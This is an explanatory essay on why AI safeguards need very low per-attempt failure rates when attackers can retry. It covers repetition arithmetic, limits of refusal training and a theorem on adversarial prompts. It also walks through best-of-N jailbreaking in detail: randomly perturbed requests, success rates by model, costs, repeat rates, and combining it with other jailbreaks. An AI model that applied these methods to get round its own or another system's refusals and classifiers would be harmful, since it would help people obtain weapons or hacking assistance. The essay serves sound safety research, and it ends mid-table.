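# How reliable AI safeguards must be when an attacker needs only one success

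## The one-success asymmetry and the conditions it depends on

Companies that run large AI models use safeguards meant to stop the models from giving harmful help, such as guidance on making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Users can try to get past the safeguards as often as the company lets them, and for some harms an attacker may need only one useful answer. A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 can therefore still fail against almost every determined attacker. How strong it has to be depends on how many attempts it will face, how much effort or money each attempt takes, and what happens after a failure.

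### The history of the idea

The reasoning is older than AI. On 12 October 1984 the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. Five people died, but Thatcher was unhurt. *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton* (Mac Eoin, 2001) quotes the IRA's statement claiming responsibility: "we only have to be lucky once", while "you will have to be lucky always". Luck was not the only factor, because before the conference the police had searched rooms on the first floor, where Thatcher would sleep, and the bomb was on the sixth.

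Computer security experts call the same problem the defender's dilemma. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc describe it through four principles in *Writing Secure Code* (Microsoft Press, 2002). The defender must protect every point, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The defender can also prepare only for known attacks, must watch constantly, and must follow rules that the attacker ignores. Libicki, Ablon and Webb later used the phrase as the title of their RAND report on cybersecurity, *The Defender's Dilemma*.

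In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson put numbers on this asymmetry. He imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to find. An IRA hacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug a year. The British Army's defender has ten million hours a year, and Anderson calculated that he would find 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that the hacker's bug is among them. Anderson's inputs give 10,000 bugs and 1%, so his error understates his case. On either figure, the hacker probably holds a bug that the defender hasn't found, with one ten-thousandth of the testing time. Anderson noted that the defender may do better if one fix removes a whole class of bugs, or if the critical part of the system is small enough to search completely.

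Anderson's hacker looks in many places for one hole, but an attacker can also keep trying the same place, like a thief turning the dial of a combination lock. In *The Problem with Automated Defenses* (2009), the security practitioner Richard Bejtlich considered automatic protection in general the easiest kind to penetrate because an intruder can try it repeatedly. Most AI safeguards are automatic in this sense.

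Yet a month earlier, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) had applied the dilemma to the intruder instead. An intruder inside a network leaves many traces, and the defender has to notice only one to start a response. The intruder has to avoid every detector, and the further the intrusion spreads, the more likely somebody is to notice. Bejtlich's argument requires that the defender can see the machines where the traces are, and security teams often can't because other departments own them. The Brighton bomber also left a trace, part of a palm print on a hotel registration card. It was enough to identify him, and the police arrested him the following June as his group prepared another bombing campaign.

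In *C2*, a post to a security mailing list, Guido (2014) objected to the dilemma on other grounds. Attackers also have limited resources and cannot invest equally in every possible opening, so they have to choose. Guido wanted defenders to study those choices and make them harder.

### The safeguards on a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so every request passes through systems the developer controls. That gives the developer several chances to intervene.

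In refusal training, the developer trains the model before release to decline harmful requests. Classifiers run during the exchange and flag user inputs or model outputs that look harmful. A classifier can be a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal signals. In account enforcement, the developer later looks for patterns of misuse and warns, restricts or bans the accounts responsible.

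Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, describes training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that no single mechanism is a perfect defence. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a similar sequence, from training to detection, monitoring and enforcement, and adds testing by a red team, people engaged to find weaknesses before real attackers do. OpenAI says in the *GPT-5.6* system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) that it matched the safeguards to the capabilities of each model in that family.

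Developers cannot simply make every check stricter, because a stricter classifier stops more harmless exchanges (false positives) along with more attacks. Anthropic acknowledges many users' complaints that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work on only one narrow request. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to an attacker. An attempt is one input and the answer to it, and *p* is the chance that a single attempt at a given harmful request succeeds. For a hosted model, *p* depends on all the safeguards together, because an attempt succeeds only if the model complies and the classifiers let the exchange through.

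### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened on the attempts before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Two in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *N* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The only alternative to *N* failures is at least one success, so

P(at least one success in *N* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

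*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formula with a *p* of 1%. The attacker's chance of at least one success rises from 1% on a single attempt to about 50% after 69 attempts, 60% after 90 and 98% after 400, even though the safeguard gets no weaker.

| Per-attempt probability *p* | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
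| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because, when *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product *pN*. If a developer cuts *p* to a tenth, the attacker needs only ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success. To keep the total chance of a success below *q* over *N* attempts, the defender must keep *p* below 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*N*), which is roughly *q*/*N* when *q* is small. Keeping the total chance under 1% over 10,000 attempts therefore requires a *p* of about one in a million.

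In *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calculates that five layers of defence, each stopping 90% of attacks, let through 0.001% of them if the layers fail independently. That is excellent protection against one attempt, but at the same odds an attacker has a 9.5% chance of at least one success over 10,000 attempts and a 63% chance over 100,000. Those attempts need not come from one person, so a developer who wants no successes at all has to count everyone's attempts.

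Jailbreak research often reports the attack success rate, or ASR@*N*, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. A model that refuses 99% of the time can therefore have an ASR of 60% if *N* is large enough, and two such rates are hard to compare unless *N* is the same for both.

### Five premises behind the slogan

The algebra is undisputed, but whether it describes a real attack depends on five premises: attempts take few resources, failed attempts carry no penalty, attempts are independent, the attacker can recognise a success, and one success is enough. The mechanisms that strengthen or weaken an AI model's safeguards mostly do so by changing one of these premises.

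Cost is the simplest to calculate. If one attempt costs *k*, the first success costs *k*/*p* on average. At an illustrative one cent per attempt, that is a dollar if *p* is 1% and $10,000 if *p* is one in a million. The higher price would deter most casual users but probably not a well-funded group. Money is only part of what deters attackers. ARI treats security as making attacks difficult, expensive or risky enough that most adversaries stay away or fail, which is close to Guido's point about limited resources.

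An attacker who can keep trying unobserved is better placed than one who might be noticed. On a hosted model, failed attempts can leave a record. OpenAI tells users that extra safety checks may depend on recent account activity as well as the request, and that they may see a notice of multiple flags. If each attempt has an independent chance *d* of alerting the developer, the chance of at least one alert in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*N*. The attacker's chance of at least one success has the same form, so repeated attempts also raise the defender's chance of detection, which is Bejtlich's reversal expressed in algebra. How much an alert helps depends on what the developer does next and how easily a banned user can return.

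The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it can understate or overstate the danger when they aren't. Nguyen and colleagues caution that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises *p*, so the formula understates the danger. It overstates the danger when attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If a model always answers 1% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, its average *p* is 1%. The formula then gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 400 attempts, but 400 attempts at the same randomly chosen request have only a 1% chance of succeeding.

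The slogan also assumes that the attacker can recognize a success. The IRA could tell whether a bomb had gone off, but a language model's answer is harder to judge, even for researchers. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, and collected 100 answers to each. When they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. When a second model scored how specific and convincing the answers were, the ASR fell to 50%, and some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. For one attack method tested on three models, the ASR was 96% by the phrase count and 2.7% by the stricter scoring. The researchers reviewed 50 of the answers that only the phrase count had treated as successes, and in 31 the model had only restated the request. The stricter scorer also makes errors, so neither 100% nor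 50% can be taken as the true rate for Llama 2-7B.

Repetition makes this worse for the attacker. Someone whose own check wrongly accepts 1% of failures has a 60% chance of at least one false success in 90 failed attempts. If the real *p* is one in a million, false successes outnumber real ones by about 10,000 to one. An attacker can often test code by running it, but testing an answer about biology may take months in a laboratory, so the premise that attackers can recognize a success is probably safer to assume for cyberattacks than for weapons.

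The last assumption is that one success is enough. Some projects need many answers, each of which the safeguards might block. Suppose a project needs ten answers and *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1% for each. With 90 attempts at each answer, the attacker has about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. With 400 attempts at each, the chance is 83%. Needing ten answers therefore protects well against an attacker who can make 900 attempts in total, but poorly against one who can make 4,000. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because one discovery then works for all ten answers.

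### Weakest links and best shots

The formula covers repeated attempts by one route, but attackers also choose their route. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian builds on 1983 work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer and uses city walls to explain three ways a city's safety can depend on its builders' work. Under total effort, the strength of the wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work. Under weakest link, the city is only as safe as the lowest stretch of its wall. Under best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

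An attacker has to get past every safeguard in a sequence, like someone climbing several walls in a row. Such a sequence can do better than Varian's best-shot case, in which only the highest wall counts, because the lower walls also help when layers fail independently. If refusal training lets through 10% of attempts and the classifiers let through 1% of what remains, *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.1%. A user can also seek the same help through different products, model versions and kinds of request. These routes are more like stretches of a single wall, since the attacker needs to get over only one. If the classifiers miss everything on one route, *p* there is 10%, and an attacker who knows about it needs ten attempts on average. Improving the classifiers on the other routes doesn't change this. A defence is only as good as its weakest point when the attacker can find that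 point and is free to use it. When searching is slow or risky, the strength of the other points also matters, because the attacker will run into them first.

Varian also shows that when a system is only as reliable as its weakest link, its reliability depends on the participant with the least to gain from protection relative to its cost. Adding participants with differing costs makes such a system less reliable, but it makes a system that depends on the participants' total effort more reliable. The weakest-link result also applies to an industry, because if several companies host models of similar ability, an attacker can go to the least protected one. The most careful company cannot raise that minimum level of protection alone.

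A weak defense does not guarantee an attack. In another of Varian's models, the attacker and defender each choose how much effort to make, and the outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to the value it places on winning. If the attacker's ratio is higher, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs to make only enough effort to keep deterring it. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

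## Why refusal training leaves a small chance of compliance

Refusal training determines how often a model complies with a harmful request before any classifier acts. It can make compliance very rare, but it cannot eliminate it because of how language models produce text.

### How training moves probability towards refusals

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The conversion gives every token a probability above zero, however low its score. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every possible answer also has a probability above zero, though for nearly all of them it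 is negligible.

Before refusal training, the model has learned to predict text from huge collections of documents, some of which contain harmful material. Developers then change its behaviour in two main ways. They can show it harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those refusals more probable. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers requests, people or another model score the answers, and the weights are adjusted to favour answers that scored well. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, making refusals more probable makes the other answers less probable in total.

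Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, since training for the score alone can make it lose other abilities. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as a trade-off between the score and this distance, and derives the best balance that any method could reach. With the standard penalty, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

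If the original model complies with a request half the time and refusals score 7λ higher than compliance, training divides the odds of compliance by e^7, or about 1,100. This lowers *p* from 50% to about 0.09%. A gap of 14λ would lower it to about one in 1.2 million, but no finite gap would lower it to zero.

Some services discard the least probable tokens before sampling, or always take the most probable one, which can make a harmful answer impossible for one exact wording of a request. But a different wording changes the probabilities and may make a harmful answer possible.

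### Where the training signal runs out

Training that scores the model's own answers can penalise only the failures that occur. If the model complies with probability *p*, and training collects *M* answers to relevant harmful requests, the expected number of failures is *pM*. When *p* is well below 1/*M*, there will probably be no failures, and the data then gives no reason to prefer a model that fails once in ten million attempts to one that fails once in a million.

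A developer who collects 100,000 answers will see about 1,000 failures when *p* is 1%, which is plenty to learn from, and about ten when *p* is one in 10,000. At one in 100,000, the developer expects a single failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. At one in a million, that chance rises to 90%. If progress stops at one in 100,000, all users together would get about 100 successes from 10 million attempts. The developer would need 10 million answers to get *p* down to one in a million and still have ten failures to learn from.

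If *p* stops falling near 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of attempts in the training run, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is about 1 − e^(−*N*/*M*). That is about 63% when *N* = *M*.

Training on written refusals weakens in a similar way. In the simplest case, where the model either refuses or complies, each example lowers the model's score for compliance by an amount proportional to *p*, the chance that it complies. The reduction when *p* is one in a million is a ten-thousandth of the reduction when *p* is 1%. Grading errors make the problem worse. If the grader wrongly marks one refusal in 1,000 as harmful and *p* is one in 100,000, then 100,000 answers contain about 100 false failures and one real one. Training would then mostly penalize refusals that were correct.

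Still, training can push *p* below 1/*M*. Penalising failures on some requests can lower *p* on similar ones that training never sampled. Developers can also sample where failures are common. If a red team finds inputs on which the model complies 10% of the time, 1,000 answers to those inputs will yield about 100 failures. And in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the developer can supply the harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it. These methods help to the extent that real attacks resemble the ones in the training data, and attackers have good reason to look for ones that don't.

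### A theorem about prompts and rare behaviours

The calculations so far assume a fixed input. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when an attacker can choose the text before the answer.

They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measure a model by the average score of the sentences it produces. They then write the model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

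P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. Good refusal training makes α very small. The theorem needs two more assumptions:

- P₋ stays bad. Whatever text comes first, its average score is no higher than some negative number γ.
- The components are distinguishable. When sentences come from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P₋ and P₊ give to the next sentence averages more than β.

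Wolf and colleagues prove that, if α is above zero, then for any margin ε some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A sufficient length for that prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β. The odds start near α and reach about αe^(β*n*) after *n* sentences, so a long enough prompt makes P₋ the more likely source, however small α is.

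The result is worrying because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. In experiments on the LLaMA family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, an α of one in a million requires a prompt of about 3.5 sentences, and an α of one in a trillion requires about 6.3. So when a behaviour becomes a million times rarer, an attacker who only repeats the same request needs a million times as many attempts, but one who can find the right prompt needs fewer than three extra sentences.

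Further theorems cover some ordinary protections. If the developer places its own instructions ahead of the conversation, the prompt length that guarantees misbehaviour grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer generates *n* answers and shows only the best-behaved, the attacker has to add only (log *n*)/β sentences to the prompt, or about 1.4 when *n* is 1,000 and β is 5. In a conversation, the model's early refusals become part of the text and make later refusals more likely, so the attacker needs more text in total. Real conversations don't always follow this pattern, since Anthropic's reviewers found that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

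The proof requires more than the common summary of the result suggests, which is that an attacker can bring out any behaviour with a nonzero probability. A model's output can always be split mathematically into a better and a worse part, but the proof also needs the worse part to stay bad after every possible prompt and to stay distinguishable from the better part. It is much less obvious that real models meet these conditions, and an occasional slip might not belong to any part that does.

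The experiments support the mechanism but do not settle this. Nobody knows how to extract the components from a real model, so the experiments used models fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins for P₋. Text from the stand-in made Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model, misbehave after about three sentences, close to the prediction. Putting instructions before this text delayed the misbehaviour by about one sentence. But the behaviours tested were attitudes (a negative form of "agreeableness" and hostility to immigration), which a model can express in one sentence. A weapons project needs long, correct answers, and a model that becomes willing to give them may still get them wrong.

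The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights, not any classifier around it. Its proof shows how to construct the prompt, but only for someone who has a good approximation of P₋, so it doesn't establish how much effort an attacker without one would need. Wolf and colleagues point out that better-aligned models require longer prompts to elicit bad behavior, and that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect them. But a limit of a few sentences would make most products useless.

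The researchers suggest that safety training may partly undo its own benefit, because it seems to make bad behaviour easier to single out as well as rarer. They estimated that β was about five times larger in the trained model than in the original one. In the formula, leaving aside the small terms, a fivefold rise in β cancels the benefit of cutting α from one in 100 to about one in ten billion. The researchers call the suggestion an open conjecture, and their estimates come from one family of 2023 models.

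### Refusals that depend on the opening words

A more specific weakness is that safety training can affect little beyond the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found this in the Gemma and Llama 2 models, where training had mostly changed the first few tokens. A refusal is usually clear from its first words, so training can get a good score by changing the opening and leaving the rest nearly as it was.

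Suppose that training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to one in 10,000, but that a model that has begun to comply still completes the harmful answer 80% of the time. Then *p* is the product of the two, only 0.008%, but any attack that gets the answer past its opening raises it to 80%. If training had also cut the chance of completion to 1%, the same attack would raise *p* only to 1%.

Qi and colleagues traced several kinds of attack to this shallowness. One of their remedies was a fine-tuning method that protects the probabilities of the early tokens, so that later training cannot easily undo the refusals. Other researchers have since tried to extend the effect of training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a version of DPO that trains in stages, and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression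 was about three times that of standard DPO on all three models tested. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The staged models were also more resistant to attacks that get past the opening. However, the 200 answers came from the same kind of data as the training examples, so the measurement is weaker evidence about unfamiliar requests.

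*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a signal that models already contain. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal state at the marker. That state separated harmful answers from harmless ones far more clearly than the state at the answer's latest word, and the separation improved as the answer went on. A developer can use this to catch a harmful answer after it has begun, although this check is closer to a classifier than to refusal training.

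### The price of refusing more

It is difficult to eliminate the small chance of compliance, *p*, with more refusal training because harmful and legitimate requests overlap. A security engineer and a criminal can ask about the same software flaw in the same words, and the model has only those words to tell them apart.

Developers usually have reason to tolerate a small chance of compliance, because training a model to refuse more malicious requests can also make it refuse more legitimate ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests on a sensitive subject, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. Cutting compliance with the malicious requests from 5% to 1% stops 40 more of them. If the same change makes the model refuse an extra 0.5% of legitimate requests, it will refuse about 5,000 more of those. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 40 would have done, so a sensible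 developer would accept far more over-refusal for biological weapons than for recreational drugs.

Recent models show the trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in its coding tests, but also refused more legitimate ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious ones least often.

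Better training can make a model handle unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. One approach is to score an answer's content instead of whether it refuses, so the model can give the safe part of a dual-use answer and leave out the rest. This creates a different kind of failure, in which the model declines an explicit request but then gives related practical details. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 tended to do this. In one case it would not name an injection dose but described how to make the injection safer.

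### Refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic tests its models with single messages, some clearly harmful and some sensitive but legitimate, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model's response did not facilitate the harm, and the over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model declined. The tests leave out the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products. The API columns show results for the model alone, and the Claude.ai columns show results with the system prompt, the instructions that Anthropic places before each conversation in its app.

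| Model | Harmless rate, API | Harmless rate, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available | 0.03% | not available |

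The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of 11, while raising over-refusal only from zero to 0.34%. Fable 5 also did better than Sonnet 5 on all four measures, so the trade-off between preventing harmful answers and avoiding over-refusal is weaker between models than within one. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with a newer version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

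These percentages are averages over many requests. As with the model that always answers 1% of them, the average doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. Anthropic also grades strictly, counting some answers that discourage drug use as harmful because of the detail they contain. On the other hand, these are mostly plain requests, and a determined attacker will try other kinds too.

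OpenAI reports that on its cyber jailbreak tests, which use harder inputs, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused has fallen nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, compared with over 99% for Sol. Getting past a refusal is only part of a successful attempt, though.

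Opus 5 and Fable 5 gave no harmful answers to Anthropic's single-message child-safety requests, but a test without failures can't distinguish a small chance of failure from none, just as a training run without failures gives no signal for reducing that chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

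The choice of attacks matters at least as much as their number. In October 2025 researchers attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original tests had found success rates near zero. Testing with a fixed list of known attacks therefore measures *p* only for that list, and *p* may be far higher for someone who has studied the defence. A useful test needs attackers who know how the safeguard works, can change their approach after each refusal, and have roughly the time and money a real adversary would spend.

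## What best-of-N jailbreaking found

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how far an attacker can get through repeated attempts alone, without knowing anything about the safeguard or learning from the model's earlier responses. The procedure makes small random changes to the form of a harmful request while keeping it readable, sends the result to the model, and repeats this with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. It needs no access to the model's internals.

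### The experiment

The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models, and allowed up to 10,000 varied attempts at each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the answers. The researchers then read every answer it had marked as harmful and corrected its mistakes. They attacked eight text models: six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two small open models from the Llama 3 family.

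Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was tried once in its plain form, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the commercial models after attempts with varied versions of the requests.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
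| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

Trying each request once, in its plain form, barely predicts these results. On that test, the number of requests that succeed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differs by at most one, but after 100 varied attempts Sonnet's attack success rate (ASR) is nearly four times Gemini's.

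The ASR also grows much more slowly than the formula for identical attempts predicts. Sonnet's ASR was 41% after 100 attempts. If every request had the same *p*, it would have been more than 99% after 1,000, but it was 63%. Some requests must be far harder than others, and the hard ones were mostly the same from model to model. When the researchers ranked the requests by the number of attempts each needed, the correlation between two models' rankings was typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means an identical order.

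On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost about $9 in total, including grading, and drew harmful answers to half of the requests. Raising the limit to 10,000 attempts multiplied the cost by 100 and raised that share to 89%. The published costs rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of attempts, even though fewer requests still need attempts late in a run. The costs therefore seem to be averages over the whole run, so a 100-attempt run may cost more than $9, though it would still be cheap.

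Best-of-N jailbreaking also worked against two better-defended systems. Circuit breakers are a training technique that disrupts a model's internal signals when it begins to produce harmful text. A Llama 3 model with circuit breakers had an ASR of 52%, against 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Cygnet, a commercial system from the company Gray Swan, adds undisclosed defences to circuit breakers. Its ASR was 5% under the standard attack and 67% after the researchers adapted the attack to it, so a developer who ran only the standard version would have greatly underestimated the system's vulnerability.

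The attack also worked on models that accept images or speech when it randomly changed how the request looked or sounded. After 7,200 attempts per request, the attack success rate ranged from 25% to 88% for images and from 59% to 87% for audio.

### Why changing the form helps

Best-of-N combines two kinds of luck, one in the model's random choice of tokens and the other in the form of the input.

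A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At temperature 1, it picks them according to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Even at 0, tiny rounding differences can still change an answer. Hughes and colleagues used this setting to separate the two kinds of luck.

They first sent each plain request 500 times without changing it. At temperature 0 the repetition achieved almost nothing on any text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 1 it achieved something, but varied inputs did much better:

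| Model | Varied inputs, 500 attempts | Gain over plain repetition | Implied ASR of plain repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 3.5 times | about 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 22 times | about 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 3.5 times | about 7% |

The paper's running text swaps the results for Sonnet and GPT-4o, according to its own cost table, so the 22-fold gain is most likely Sonnet's. If so, Sonnet was the most consistent of the three models at refusing plain requests, but this consistency gave it little protection once the inputs varied.

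The researchers then ran the varied attack at temperature 0. The attack success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore protects a model less than an operator might hope, because the attacker can still add randomness by varying the prompt.

The successful changes followed no obvious pattern. The researchers found no significant relationship between the content of a request and the changes that worked on it. When they showed the models lists of successful and failed inputs, the models' descriptions did not distinguish the two groups. A developer would therefore struggle to block the successful variations in advance, though thousands of odd versions of one request would stand out as a group.

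*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured the two kinds of luck separately on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each harmful request, Biroli drew 100 random variations and collected 300 answers to each. The variations were mostly made by adding noise to the model's numerical representation of the input, with a check on variations of the text itself. The results fit a statistical model in which each request has its own maximum chance of success and most variations are well below it. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted values imply an average *p* of about 1.2% and a *p* of about 12% for the most favourable variations. An attacker who keeps drawing new variations is therefore mostly searching for a favourable one.

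### Whether a success works twice

If success depends on luck, an input that has worked once may not work again. Hughes and colleagues sent each of their successful inputs another 100 times and reported that about 20% of the repeats worked. At temperature 1, the averages were 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most inputs worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

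Even a repeat rate of 20% is usually far higher than the attacker's original chance of success. Suppose that one variation in 50 works on a quarter of attempts and the other 49 never work. The average *p* is then 0.5%, and the attacker needs 200 attempts, on average, for the first success. That success must have come from a variation that works 25% of the time, so repeating the same input takes about four attempts, on average, to succeed again. At a repeat rate of 20%, ten more attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one more success. These inputs are not universal jailbreaks, because each contains one particular request and a new request requires a new search.

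Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) go further and argue that published success rates are systematically inflated. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judge (the model that grades the answers) rated the answer harmful in all ten of ten separate verdicts. Compared with a single verdict, this lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target model and judge. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the inconsistency came from the grading.

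Their result is therefore a strong argument against using noisy judges, but only weak evidence that the jailbreaks don't work. When all ten verdicts had to agree that an answer was a success, one attack had an ASR of 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. Some of the tests used only ten requests, so a single changed verdict could move the ASR by ten points. Hughes and colleagues had less reason to worry about false successes because they read the flagged answers themselves, as any real attacker would also have to do.

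### What the experiment left out

The best-of-N figures mainly show how well refusal training held up in 2024. The experiment tested few of a hosted model's other safeguards. The researchers turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Nobody banned their accounts, although the procedure allowed up to 1.59 million attempts per model. Anthropic, whose models were among the targets, supplied computing credits. An outsider who sent the same traffic might be banned.

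The researchers also counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete, though a partial answer can be much less useful than a full one. They report that most successes were comprehensive but don't say how many would have been enough to cause harm.

Other features of the experiment make the attack look weaker than it could be. The procedure stopped working on a request as soon as the automatic grader reported a success. If the researchers later rejected that success, the request counted as a failure, even though thousands of attempts remained unused. They attribute the apparent levelling-off on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this rule. They also put little effort into choosing the random changes. Repeated attempts made other attacks more effective too. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another jailbreak had an ASR of only 6.3% by itself, but combining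 it with best-of-N cut the attempts needed to reach an ASR of 74% from 6,000 to 218.

Hughes and colleagues published the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and added that the attack was similarly effective against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models and the original eight are now old.

Researchers have since trained models that resist this attack much better. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a new training method cut best-of-N's ASR after 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. A rival method cut Gemma's ASR further, to 8%. Extra attempts also helped the attacker little against some of the trained models. With one of the other methods tested, Llama 2's ASR rose only from 17% after 1,200 attempts to 22% after 7,200. However, these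 are very small models, and the researchers ran the attack with its original settings, which had produced a misleadingly low ASR of 5% for Cygnet.

### Plain repetition on newer models

Some later studies measure what happens when somebody sends a harmful request again and again without changing it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, did this with 100 requests as a baseline for other attacks:

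| Model | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
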